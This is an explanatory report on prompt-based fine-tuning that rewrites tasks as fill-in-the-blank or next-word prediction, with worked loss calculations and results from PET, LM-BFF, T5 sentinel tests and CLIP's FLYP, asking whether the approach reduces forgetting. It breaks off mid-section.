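# Prompt-based fine-tuning that imitates pretraining, and whether it preserves a model's existing capabilities

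## What is prompt-based fine-tuning, and what is it meant to preserve?

Prompt-based fine-tuning adapts a language model to a new task by rewriting the task's examples to resemble the exercise from which the model first learned language, then training the model further on them. Sentiment classification, which means deciding whether a text is favourable or unfavourable, shows how this differs from the older method. Suppose the text is a film review that reads "No reason to watch it."

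The older method, classifier-head fine-tuning, adds a small new layer to the model. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a language model that represents each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) as a vector, a list of numbers. To sort reviews, the developer attaches a classifier head, a layer that converts one of those vectors into probabilities for "positive" and "negative". In the larger version of BERT, a vector has 1,024 entries, so a head for two classes needs 2,048 new weights. These start out random, whereas earlier training has already set the model's other weights, about 340 million of them. Fine-tuning then adjusts the new and old weights together.

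Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, change the text instead of adding to the model. The review becomes "No reason to watch it. It was ___." A model like BERT already has a layer that assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling a blank, so one can compare the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". The fixed text added to the review is the template, and "great" and "terrible" are the label words that stand for the two classes. Training raises the probability of the correct label word by updating the existing weights, without adding new ones. According to *Prompting*, an overview in The Gradient by one of the method's inventors, the method is appealing because one would expect the model to give "terrible" a higher probability than "great" here even before any training on reviews.

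### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The earlier training is called pretraining. The developer hides part of a passage and trains the model to predict what is missing. This needs no human labels because the hidden text is the correct answer. Three versions of this task are relevant to this report.

BERT's pretraining task is masked language modelling, in which the model predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. Devlin and colleagues trained it on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, selecting 15% of the tokens in each passage at random for prediction. The symbol that marks a blank appears throughout pretraining but not in classifier-head fine-tuning. To reduce this mismatch, they put the symbol in only 80% of the selected positions, with a random token in 10% and the original token in the remaining 10%. A fill-in-the-blank template addresses the same mismatch by putting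 the symbol in every fine-tuning example.

T5, a Google model that both reads and generates text, was trained by span corruption, in which a special marker called a sentinel token replaces each missing stretch of text and the model has to produce the missing stretches. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) points out that a T5 model with only this training has never received an input without sentinels, and that every answer it learned to give begins with one. Whether a template resembles pretraining therefore depends on the model, and an ordinary English question is less familiar to T5 than it looks to a person.

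The third exercise is next-word prediction, the one behind the GPT series and today's chat models. The model reads from left to right, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

For such a model the blank naturally goes at the end.

Fine-tuning resumes training from the pretrained weights on a much smaller and narrower set of examples. At each step, an algorithm computes how the error on a few examples would change with each weight, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The learning rate controls the size of these moves. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over each task's data at a low learning rate, and each result took at most an hour on specialised hardware. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*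 (2026) describes a longer sequence now in use, with pretraining followed by fine-tuning on examples of following instructions and then reinforcement learning for reasoning or human preferences. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights.

The error that ordinary fine-tuning minimizes doesn't measure whether the model keeps its earlier abilities. The same weights serve many purposes, so a change that helps with film reviews can alter predictions about chemistry. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, with two million parameters, on addition, then reversing digits, then sorting them, then addition modulo 1,000. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

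In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze different parts of models during further training and traced forgetting largely to the output layer, specifically to the weights for tokens that the new data rarely contain. This raises some concern about prompt-based fine-tuning, which keeps the word-prediction layer and trains it on a handful of label words, but they did not test that case.

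### Three methods that share a word

"Prompting" refers to several procedures that affect a model's weights very differently. The best-known one leaves the weights unchanged. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could attempt a task from a written instruction alone (zero-shot) or from an instruction followed by a few worked examples (in-context learning). The examples affect only the current answer.

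Training a soft prompt also leaves the model frozen. The developer places a series of trainable vectors, which need not correspond to any words, in front of the input and adjusts only those. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* applied this method to T5. The Gradient notes that the method matched full fine-tuning on a demanding language benchmark only in models with more than ten billion parameters.

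Prompt-based fine-tuning keeps the words of the template fixed and trains the model. Schick and Schütze (2020) developed the procedure in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, where they trained models on hand-written fill-in-the-blank patterns.

| Method | What training changes | Source of the answer | Getting the original model back |
|---|---|---|---|
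| Prompting a frozen model | Nothing | Word-prediction layer | It never changed |
| Training a soft prompt | The added vectors | Word-prediction layer | Remove the vectors |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | The model's weights | Word-prediction layer | Needs a saved copy |
| Classifier-head fine-tuning | The model's weights and a new head | New head | Needs a saved copy |

Some methods belong to more than one row because they train the weights and a soft prompt together. Whether the weights are frozen matters because prompting's reputation for preserving what a model knows comes from methods that freeze them. In their survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) list the absence of catastrophic forgetting as an advantage of prompting a frozen model, because its parameters do not change. They say soft prompts retain knowledge too. They list no such advantage for updating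 the weights under a fixed template, and warn that a model tuned this way on one task may do poorly on another.

### Learning and retention

Prompt-based fine-tuning doesn't freeze the model's weights, so the argument that it does less damage to existing capabilities depends on the task's similarity to pretraining. According to this argument, the model can already partly do such a task, so its initial error is low. A low error requires only small changes to the weights, which destroy less of what the model can already do.

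Research outside the prompting literature gives this reasoning some support. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derive a limit on how much a model can forget in one training step, which is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current training loss. A template that lowers the loss therefore lowers this limit, though actual forgetting may be well below it with or without the template. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that models which had seen a little of a specialised domain during pretraining began fine-tuning at a lower loss, needed less adaptation and forgot less. However, *MIXSD* (2026), a study of teaching models new facts, found that the size of the weight change predicted forgetting much less well than its direction did, because a small change in a sensitive direction can cause more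 forgetting than a large one elsewhere.

The argument also conflates two claims: that a matching template helps a model learn the new task better or from fewer examples, and that it helps the model keep more of its earlier capabilities. Gao and colleagues make the first claim. They write that their approach "reduces the gap between pre-training and fine-tuning" and so works better with few examples. They test this by measuring accuracy on the new task, which is the right test for that claim but doesn't measure whether the model kept its earlier capabilities.

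A model's score on a new task doesn't show how well it has kept its existing capabilities. A better start might reduce forgetting if it let training stop sooner, but better learning can also come with more forgetting. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and found that forgetting rose almost linearly as the error on the new data fell. Marek and colleagues added a penalty for changed predictions on earlier text, and their model then improved at mathematics with very little forgetting. They also found that in one case LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices in place of the full weights, learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more.

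The word "forgetting" makes the two claims easier to confuse. Ma, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Continual Few-Shot Relation Extractors*, trained a model to recognise relations between people, places and organisations, a few new relations at a time. They argue that their template, which turns classification into filling a gap, steers the model towards general knowledge of the task and so mitigates forgetting. They measured whether the model still recognised relations from earlier rounds, which tests retention of earlier fine-tuning but not of abilities from pretraining. Their method also rehearsed stored examples, so the retention cannot be credited to the template alone. Schick and Schütze expected that forgetting could occur even though their format matched pretraining, so they continued some of the pretraining exercise alongside the new task.

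### How to measure what is lost

The most general measure uses the pretraining error itself. Take a body of reference text that stands for what the model handled before. The model's loss on it, $L_{\text{ref}}$, is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next (or fills the blank). *MIXSD* defines forgetting as the rise in this loss:

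$$F = L_{\text{ref}}(\text{after}) - L_{\text{ref}}(\text{before})$$

With natural logarithms, a rise of 0.1 per token means that the geometric average of the correct tokens' probabilities has fallen by about 10%. The number is negative if fine-tuning improves the model on the reference text.

The choice of reference text matters a good deal. If the original model generates the text itself, the rise in loss equals the KL divergence between the old model and the new one, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

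$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{before}}}\left[\log p_{\text{before}}(x)-\log p_{\text{after}}(x)\right] = D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{before}}\,\|\,p_{\text{after}})$$

This version is never negative. It counts any departure from the old behaviour, including improvements, so strictly it measures change. Marek and colleagues hold that forgetting is change in the outputs on earlier data. Kalajdzievski uses a similar measure, scoring the fine-tuned model against the original model's predictions, because accuracy can hide how much a model has changed. After fine-tuning on a set of instructions, the Llama 2 model's accuracy on a multiple-choice reasoning test fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it gave the same answer as before on just 67.2% of the questions. Some of the other answers must have moved from one wrong option to another, but the model's answers clearly changed much more than the two-point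 drop suggests.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, address the same problem by comparing answers to individual questions. An item counts as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before training and incorrectly after, so gains on other items cannot cancel it out. If a model guesses at random between two options both before and after training, about a quarter of the items ($0.5 \times 0.5$) will count as forgotten even though no knowledge was lost. Harmon and colleagues therefore subtract the number of such flips expected by chance. Their correction assumes that the guesses before and after training are independent. Two versions of the same model probably tend to make similar guesses, in which case the correction subtracts too much. With this measure, they found mostly low to moderate forgetting across nearly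 30 combinations of model and training procedure, with larger losses on questions about culture and general knowledge.

Other tests measure particular abilities. Zero-shot accuracy shows what the model can do from a prompt alone, and *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (2021) tries to protect it by penalising changes to the weights it most depends on. In-context learning needs a separate test, since a model might keep its facts but lose the ability to follow examples. *MIXSD* includes one in which the prompt shows ten input-output pairs for a simple operation, such as reversing a number, and the model must apply the operation to a new input. To test recall of facts, *Can Pretrained Language Models (Yet) Reason Deductively?* (2022) had BERT fill in blanks such as "a flea is a parasitic ___" before and after training it on reasoning, and found heavy losses even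 when the training also took a fill-in-the-blank form.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its record: of the answers to which it gives 80% probability, about 80% should be right. A model can keep its accuracy and become badly overconfident. (In writing on prompts the word often has a narrower sense, correcting a model's built-in preference for one label word over another.)

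Refusal differs from the other capabilities because a chat model learns to decline harmful requests after pretraining, so there is no obvious reason why a format that imitates pretraining would protect it. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that draw a response judged harmful, and a rise means the model refuses less reliably. A low loss on encyclopaedia text is little evidence that refusals have survived. Kalajdzievski shows examples of lost safety behaviour in the Llama 2 chat model after fine-tuning on text as benign as recent news articles.

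## How is a new task rewritten as a pretraining task?

Rewriting a task starts with choosing a template and label words. For Pattern-Exploiting Training (PET), Schick and Schütze wrote four templates for restaurant reviews rated from one to five stars. One puts "It was ___." before the review, and another puts "All in all, it was ___." after it. All four use the label words "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great". For news stories, the label words are section names, such as "Sports" and "Business".

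*Automatically Identifying Words That Can Serve as Labels for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2020) states that a label word should fit the blank if and only if its class is the correct one. "Delicious" would be a poor choice for favourable restaurant reviews, because some of them praise only the service.

### From a review to a training step

Take the review "Delicious food!", whose correct label is positive, with "great" and "terrible" as the label words. The template turns it into "Delicious food! It was ___." The model reads this text and computes a vector $h$ at the blank. Its word-prediction layer already holds a vector $w$ for every token in the vocabulary, and the score of a class is the dot product of $h$ with the vector of that class's label word. If $x$ is the review, $T(x)$ the review inside its template and $v(y)$ the label word for class $y$, then

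$$s(y\mid x)=w_{v(y)}\cdot h_{T(x)}$$

A softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. In PET that total covers the label words only:

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{s(y\mid x)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{s(y'\mid x)}}$$

Suppose the model gives "great" a score of 4 and "terrible" a score of 2. Then

$$q(\text{positive}\mid x)=\frac{e^{4}}{e^{4}+e^{2}}=\frac{54.6}{54.6+7.4}\approx 0.88$$

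which leaves about 0.12 for the negative class. The loss is the cross-entropy, which for one example is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class: $-\ln 0.88\approx 0.13$. If the correct label were negative, the loss would be $-\ln 0.12\approx 2.13$.

The slope of the loss with respect to each word's score is the word's predicted probability minus its correct probability. Here, training pushes the score for "great" up and the score for "terrible" down with a strength of 0.12. With the opposite label, the strength would be 0.88. The training algorithm carries this error back through every layer and adjusts all the model's weights. Schick and Schütze used a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 16 examples.

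PET's loss compares only the label words, whereas the pretraining loss uses a softmax over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the model gives "great" 22%, "terrible" 3%, and the other 75% to words such as "good" and "delicious". PET ignores that 75%, so its loss is $-\ln(0.22/0.25)\approx 0.13$. The pretraining loss for the answer "great" would be $-\ln 0.22\approx 1.51$, and reducing it would mean lowering the probabilities of "good" and "delicious", which also fit the sentence. PET does not directly train the probabilities of those words, but they can still shift because they depend on the same weights.

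Even a leading space can affect how closely the rewritten task resembles ordinary text. Gao and colleagues used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT whose vocabulary has one token for "great" at the start of a text and another for "great" after a space. The label word has to be the second token. Gao and colleagues also adapted the method to numerical ratings by treating the two label words as the ends of a scale. With "terrible" at one star and "great" at five, the probabilities above give $0.12\times 1+0.88\times 5\approx 4.5$ stars.

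### Answers longer than one token

A blank in a BERT-style model holds a single token, so the original PET cannot use a label word that the model's vocabulary splits in two. Schick and Schütze (2020) removed this limit in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*. If "terrible" consists of the tokens "terri" and "ble", they put two blanks in the template and compute the probability of each token at its own blank. They fill in the more probable token, then run the model again to get a new probability for the other. The score for "terrible" is the first token's probability multiplied by this new probability.

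Repeating this for every training example would take too much compute, so during training they calculate both probabilities in a single pass through the model. The resulting products don't add up to one across the classes. Cross-entropy would then reward the model for making irrelevant words less likely, which has no effect on the choice between classes. They therefore use a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the log probability of the correct answer exceeds that of every wrong answer by at least 1.

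Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, limited answers to one token when they trained ModernBERT-Large-Instruct, a newer BERT-style model that answers questions by filling a blank. If no single word expressed the answer, they listed the options in the text and had the model fill in A, B, C or D. This keeps the form of the pretraining task, but the letter has no meaning of its own, so the model has to connect it to the right option. Only 120 million of the 396 million examples in the instruction collection they used had one-token answers, and the limit ruled out the rest.

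T5 has no such limit, because it generates its answer token by token. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced T5, illustrates span corruption with the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week." Span corruption drops 15% of the tokens at random, in this case "for", "inviting" and "last". A single placeholder token, called a sentinel, replaces each run of neighbouring dropped tokens. The sentinels appear in the table as ⟨A⟩, ⟨B⟩ and ⟨C⟩.

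| Use | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Thank you ⟨A⟩ me to your party ⟨B⟩ week. | ⟨A⟩ for inviting ⟨B⟩ last ⟨C⟩ |
| Factual query in the same format | Barack Obama is a ⟨A⟩ by profession. | ⟨A⟩ politician ⟨B⟩ |
| T5's usual fine-tuning format | translate English to German: That is good. | Das ist gut. |

The factual query comes from Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran (2023), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models*. It puts a sentinel where the answer belongs, and the target has the same form as in pretraining. The format in the last row, which T5's developers used for fine-tuning, has no sentinels on either side. (The next section covers tests of whether the sentinels matter.)

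The probability of a T5 output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an answer of three words needs no special treatment. One complication is that T5 may keep writing after the second sentinel, and several outputs can then contain the same answer. Kazemi and colleagues ignore the extra text, $t$, and add up the probabilities of all the outputs that give the same answer, $e$, to a query, $q$:

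$$P(e\mid q)=\sum_{t}P(\langle A\rangle\; e\;\langle B\rangle\; t\mid q)$$

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.25 to an output with the answer "lawyer", and 0.20 and 0.10 to two outputs with the answer "politician" that differ only in their extra text. "Politician" wins with a total probability of 0.30, although the most probable single output has the answer "lawyer".

*FewshotQA* (2021) applies the same idea to questions about a passage. A BERT-style model normally answers these by predicting where in the passage the answer starts and ends, which is unlike anything in its pretraining. *FewshotQA* instead adds a mask to the input and trains a text-to-text model to fill it with the answer.

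### Searching for label words and templates

Writing prompts by hand takes trial and error, and with few labelled examples it is hard to tell which prompt is best. Gao and colleagues automated the search with a method called LM-BFF. They used 16 training examples per class and compared candidate prompts on a development set of the same size.

To find label words, they fix the template and rank every word in the vocabulary for each class by the sum of its log probabilities of filling the blank in that class's training examples, using the pretrained model before any fine-tuning. For a task with two classes, they keep the top 100 words for each, which leaves 10,000 possible pairs. They measure how accurately the pretrained model classifies the training examples with each pair and keep the best 100 pairs. They then fine-tune a model with each of these and choose the pair that does best on the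 development set.

For film reviews, the search ranked the label words "irresistible" and "pathetic" first. In a task that asks whether one sentence implies another, one of the top three sets of label words used "Hi" for "implies". Gao and colleagues could not explain why such words sometimes work.

One way to find templates is to fix the label words and have T5 fill in the text around them. For the negative review in the first section, the input would be "No reason to watch it. ⟨A⟩ terrible ⟨B⟩". If T5 fills the first gap with "A" and the second with "one.", the template is "A ___ one."

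A template has to suit every example, so Gao and colleagues search for the text with the highest total log probability across the training set, with each example's own label word filled in. They use beam search, which builds candidates one token at a time and keeps only the most probable at each step, here about 100. They then fine-tune a model with each finished template and again choose by accuracy on the development set. For film reviews, the top three templates were "A ___ one.", "A ___ piece." and "All in all ___."

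T5 tends to produce natural wording, which probably makes a template more like pretraining text. But the search picks the final template only by its accuracy on the new task, so it can't be expected to find the one that best preserves the model's other abilities.

### Combining several templates

Schick and Schütze avoid choosing a single template by using all of them. They fine-tune a separate model for each template, three times over with different random seeds, because results from small training sets vary between runs. The models then label a large collection of unlabelled examples together. For each example, PET averages the raw scores that the models give to a class:

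$$s(y\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{p}a_p\,s_p(y\mid x)}{\sum_{p}a_p}$$

Here $s_p$ is the score under template $p$, and the weight $a_p$ is the template's accuracy on the training examples before fine-tuning. Suppose one template has a weight of 0.8 and gives "great" and "terrible" scores of 4 and 2, while another has a weight of 0.4 and gives them scores of 1 and 2. The weighted averages are 3 and 2, which a softmax turns into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Before the softmax, PET divides the scores by a temperature of 2, which brings the probabilities closer together, at 0.62 and 0.38.

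These probabilities serve as soft labels for training a final model, a step called distillation. A soft label of 0.62 records the ensemble's uncertainty, which the label "positive" alone would not. A variant called iPET adds several rounds in which the models label examples for one another, with five times as many examples in each round as in the one before.

PET's final model is an ordinary classifier with a newly added head. Only PET's intermediate models keep the fill-in-the-blank format, so any argument that the format protects earlier abilities applies to them and not to the classifier the developer ends up using. Gao and colleagues skip distillation and use either their best template or several models together, so their final models keep the word-prediction layer.

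A task does not need many templates. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, Schick and Schütze wrote 23 templates for each of three tasks and found that four were enough to come close to the accuracy of all 23.

### Models that predict the next word

A next-word predictor uses only the preceding text, so the blank has to come last. If a template put the blank before a news story, the model would have to predict the story's section without using the story. The developer therefore writes the task as a text to be continued, such as "Delicious food! It was", and compares the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" as the next word.

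A task with a longer answer can be written as text for the model to continue. The T5 paper gives the example "translate English to German: That is good. target: Das ist gut." The model trains on the whole string by ordinary next-word prediction. After training, the user gets a translation by supplying everything up to and including "target:" and letting the model continue.

Dou, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *VRLLM*, used a recent model of this kind, Llama 3.2 1B, to classify billions of Visa payment records. They wrote each record out as 600 to 1,300 tokens of text and trained the model to predict a final 0 or 1, computing the loss on that token alone. Unlike in PET, they computed the loss over the whole vocabulary and limited the choice to 0 or 1 only when classifying new records.

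They also froze the word-prediction layer, to which Han and colleagues traced much of the forgetting, and trained small added matrices amounting to 1.8% of the parameters. The task has the same form as pretraining, next-word prediction, but its content, a long list of transaction fields ending in a 0 or 1, is probably unlike most of the text in Llama's pretraining.

### Tasks that resist rewriting

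Gao and colleagues warn that their method favours tasks with short inputs and few classes. *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* includes a task with many classes, in which bank customers' queries are sorted into 77 kinds of request. The kinds could not each be represented by a single token, and the version of PET with several blanks was too slow. Schick and Schütze therefore turned the task into yes-or-no questions about whether a query matched a kind of request. For every correct pair in the training data, they added four incorrect ones. Classifying one query this way requires running the model 77 times, so they distilled the result into an ordinary classifier with 77 outputs.

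Labelling every word in a text is harder still. In named entity recognition, a model has to find each name and classify it as a person, a place or something else. A template can cover only one stretch of text at a time, as in "Obama was born in America. Obama is a ___ entity." Any stretch could be a name, so each one needs its own query. *Template-free Prompt Tuning for Few-shot NER* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) counts 21 queries for the first sentence of this example, including those that contain the full stop. A text of $n$ tokens has $n(n+1)/2$ stretches, or 465 for a sentence of 30 tokens.

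Their alternative drops the template. The model reads the sentence once and predicts a word at every position. It is trained to repeat ordinary words and to replace each name with a label word. For example, "Obama" becomes "John", the label word for any person. This was up to 1,930 times faster than using a template, and it still needs no new weights. However, it resembles pretraining less closely. BERT's pretraining sometimes leaves a selected word in place and trains the model to predict that same word, but here the model must learn to predict "John" where the text says "Obama".

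## Does imitating pretraining make fine-tuning work better?

Imitating pretraining usually makes fine-tuning work better when there are few labelled examples. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 15 English tasks with 16 examples per class, using either a classifier head or a hand-written template with label words. The template did better on 12 of the 15 tasks. On film reviews, accuracy was 92.7% with the template and 81.4% with the head. On SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, the figures were 77.2% and 48.4%.

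The reported average gain of 11 points is for the full method, which also searches for templates automatically and places solved examples in the input. With a hand-written template alone, averaging the same scores gives a gain of a little under 9 points.

The template did worse than the head at sorting questions by type, recognising paraphrases and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. In judging grammar, the template scored 9 and the head 34, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. Gao and colleagues point out that ungrammatical sentences are unlike the text RoBERTa learned from. That fits the idea that resemblance to pretraining matters, though scores on this task varied a lot between training sets.

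Prompt-based fine-tuning works better partly because the model can already do some tasks when they are posed as filling in a blank. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa classified 83.6% of film reviews correctly this way, more than it did with a classifier head after training. But the template also helped on a task the model couldn't already do. On RTE, which tests whether one text implies another, RoBERTa scored 51.3% before fine-tuning, slightly worse than always giving the more common answer. After training on 32 examples, it reached 69.1% with the fill-in-the-blank template and 54.4% with a classifier head.

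Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, expressed the advantage as a number of training examples. They trained RoBERTa both ways on amounts of data ranging from 10 examples to the full dataset, in 1,892 runs. Let $n(a)$ be the number of examples a method needs to reach accuracy $a$. If the head needs 500 examples to reach 70% and the template needs 200, then the template is worth 300 examples at that accuracy. They average this difference over the range of accuracies that both methods reach:

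$$A=\frac{1}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}\int_{a_{\min}}^{a_{\max}}\big[n_{\text{head}}(a)-n_{\text{template}}(a)\big]\,da$$

They also repeated the experiment with random first names as label words, so the model had to learn from scratch that, say, "Maria" stands for "yes". The table gives the number of examples gained over a classifier head on five of their tasks.

| Task | Ordinary label words | First names as label words |
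|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 3,506 ± 536 | 3,355 ± 612 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 752 ± 46 | 453 ± 90 |
| RTE (a smaller implication task) | 282 ± 34 | −122 ± 62 |
| CB (an implication task with 250 examples) | 90 ± 2 | 12 ± 1 |
| WiC (does a word have the same sense twice?) | −424 ± 74 | −70 ± 160 |

These figures use the best template for each task, which slightly favours templates. The benefit matters mainly when data is scarce. On MNLI, 3,500 examples is less than 1% of the 392,702 available for training, so a developer with the whole dataset would hardly notice the difference. On SNLI, Gao and colleagues found that their full method and the classifier head performed equally well at around 256 examples per class.

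### Adding sentinels to T5

T5 allows a more direct test of imitation, because a developer can add or omit the sentinels from its pretraining without changing the task. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* describes such a test with frozen weights and a trained soft prompt. It compares plain T5, T5 with a sentinel at the start of every target, and T5 pretrained for up to 100,000 more steps on next-word prediction.

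Adding the sentinel helped little, but further pretraining helped at every model size. Plain T5 was erratic. On many tasks its mid-sized versions scored zero because they never produced a valid label. Most often they copied part of the input or returned an empty string. The largest version, with 11 billion parameters, did well under all three conditions.

This only partly imitated span corruption, since the inputs still had no gaps to fill. The result also may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning, because the model's weights were frozen. *The Power of Scale* predicts that ordinary fine-tuning would easily overcome T5's tendency to produce sentinels, while a soft prompt alone may not.

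When fine-tuning updates the weights, sentinels make little difference to the final score. In one test, a question like "What is the capital of Illinois?" ended with a sentinel, and the target was the same sentinel followed by "Springfield". On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, a T5-style model scored 84.9 without sentinels and 85.1 with them. A sparse model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, scored 86.6 either way. On grammar correction, the sparse model's score rose from 22.2 to 22.9 with sentinels, while the ordinary model's fell from 22.3 to 22.1. Using several sentinels per example, as in pretraining, also brought no general benefit.

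Both models fit their training data faster with sentinels, as one would expect if the format made the task more familiar. But their answers on new examples weren't consistently better.

The further pretraining of T5 changes the model to suit the prompt, instead of the other way around, as is usual. It took a tenth as many steps as the original pretraining, but the developer has to do it only once for all tasks. *HTLM* (2021) matches the model and prompts from the start, by pretraining the model on the HTML of web pages so that prompts can use the structure of a page.

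Another option is to train a model on prompts. T0 is the adapted T5 trained further on more than 60 datasets, written in hundreds of templates. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) found that T0 could do RTE without examples, while the other models they tried, including GPT-3, were barely better than chance.

### What causes the gains

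A template might help because it tells the model what the task is. Webson and Pavlick tested this with more than 30 templates for RTE and similar tasks. Some gave an instruction, such as asking whether one can infer the second sentence from the first. Others put an irrelevant remark between the two sentences, such as one about boiling bonito flakes for stock. Models learned just as fast with the irrelevant remarks as with the instructions, regardless of the number of examples.

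Misleading templates, such as one asking whether the text is sports news, had mixed effects. Every model did worse with at least one kind of misleading template than with proper instructions, but there was no consistent pattern in which kind. Label words mattered much more than the meaning of the template, and "yes" and "no" worked best.

*Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters* (2021) removes the prompt's wording altogether. Its "null prompts" consist of only the input and a blank, and they reached accuracy comparable to hand-written templates. But in Webson and Pavlick's tests, null prompts did far worse overall than any other kind.

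The position of the blank probably explains some of this disagreement. Results for Webson and Pavlick's null prompts varied widely. With ALBERT, a relative of BERT, a blank between the two sentences worked nearly as well as the average instruction after training on 32 examples. Gao and colleagues saw a similar effect on SNLI, where accuracy fell from 77.2% to 65.8% when they moved the blank from the middle to the end and dropped the punctuation.

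*Clinical information extraction for Low-resource languages with Few-shot learning* (2024), a later test on German medical text, gives more support to null prompts. They lowered accuracy by about one point with 50 examples or fewer and raised it slightly with 100 or 400. Only the drop at 50 examples, from 85.6% to 84.6%, was statistically significant.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that the model follows the template as an instruction. They are less informative about whether resemblance to pretraining matters, because even a null prompt keeps the blank and the word-prediction layer. An irrelevant remark about stock also resembles ordinary pretraining text.

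Changing the label words tests the resemblance more severely, since the "correct" word may then be one that the pretrained model would never choose. Gao and colleagues tried several pairs on film reviews:

| Word for positive / negative | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| great / terrible | 92.7% |
| cat / dog | 91.5% |
| dog / cat | 86.2% |
| terrible / great | 83.2% |
| Classifier head | 81.4% |

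RoBERTa apparently associates "cat" with positive sentiment more than "dog", for reasons Gao and colleagues could not explain. Averaging the results for the two ways of assigning these words to the labels removes that bias and gives about 89%, so the template keeps roughly two thirds of its advantage over the classification head even when the label words have no relevant meaning.

Swapping "great" and "terrible" is a harsher test because it turns every right answer into a wrong one, so the model must have started at about 16% accuracy. After fine-tuning, it still matched or slightly outperformed the classifier head, though its results varied widely between training sets.

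The effect of using first names as label words in Le Scao and Rush's experiment varied widely by task. The template kept almost all of its benefit on MNLI, lost most of it on CB, and did worse than a classification head on RTE. They suggest that with enough data a model learns the words' new meanings and still benefits from the template, but with little data it depends more on what the words already mean.

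The argument about forgetting relies on a matching template giving the model a low initial error. A low initial error clearly helps when examples are few, but a template can also improve learning even when the initial error is not low.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Making Pretrained Language Models Good Long-tailed Learners*, trace much of the remaining benefit to the output layer. They tested BERT on five datasets in which many classes have few examples. They mainly measured F1, which penalises both missed and false detections, averaged so that rare classes count as much as common ones. BERT scored 62.6 with an ordinary classifier head and 70.4 with a template. They then changed the classifier head step by step to resemble BERT's word-prediction layer.

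Changing the head's activation function, the simple non-linear step inside it, lowered the score to 59.8. Adding the template to the input with this head lowered it further, to 58.9. Leaving out the template and adding layer normalization, which rescales a vector before the final calculation, raised the score to 67.1. Copying the normalization's learned values from the word-prediction layer raised it to 68.7. The altered head therefore recovered about 6 of the 8 points gained with the template, without using a blank in the text or label words.

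In a smaller test with 32 training examples per task, the same head recovered 3.5 of about 6 points on average, though results varied a lot between tasks. So the format of the text may matter more when data is very scarce. Even then, much of the benefit seems to come from reusing the pretrained output layer. Han, Song and Park traced forgetting largely to the same layer, so reusing it may help a model learn a new task without helping it keep its existing capabilities.

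### Fine-tuning an image model with its own pretraining loss

Image models provide a test in which the developer can keep the prompts and change only the loss. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, used CLIP, an OpenAI model pretrained on images and their captions. CLIP has an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$, each of which produces a vector. For a batch of $B$ images $I_i$ with captions $T_i$, its contrastive loss is

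$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{f(I_i)\cdot g(T_i)}}{\sum_{j}e^{f(I_i)\cdot g(T_j)}}+\log\frac{e^{f(I_i)\cdot g(T_i)}}{\sum_{j}e^{f(I_j)\cdot g(T_i)}}\right]$$

The left-hand term is low when each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The right-hand term is low when each caption is more similar to its own image than to the other images. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with texts such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picking the closest.

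Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP adds a classifier and trains it together with the image encoder, using cross-entropy. Goyal and colleagues' method, FLYP, turns each label into a caption and continues training both encoders with the contrastive loss. They tested the resulting models on new images from the same source as the training data, and under distribution shift, where the classes stay the same but the images are of a different kind, such as sketches or pictures from other cameras.

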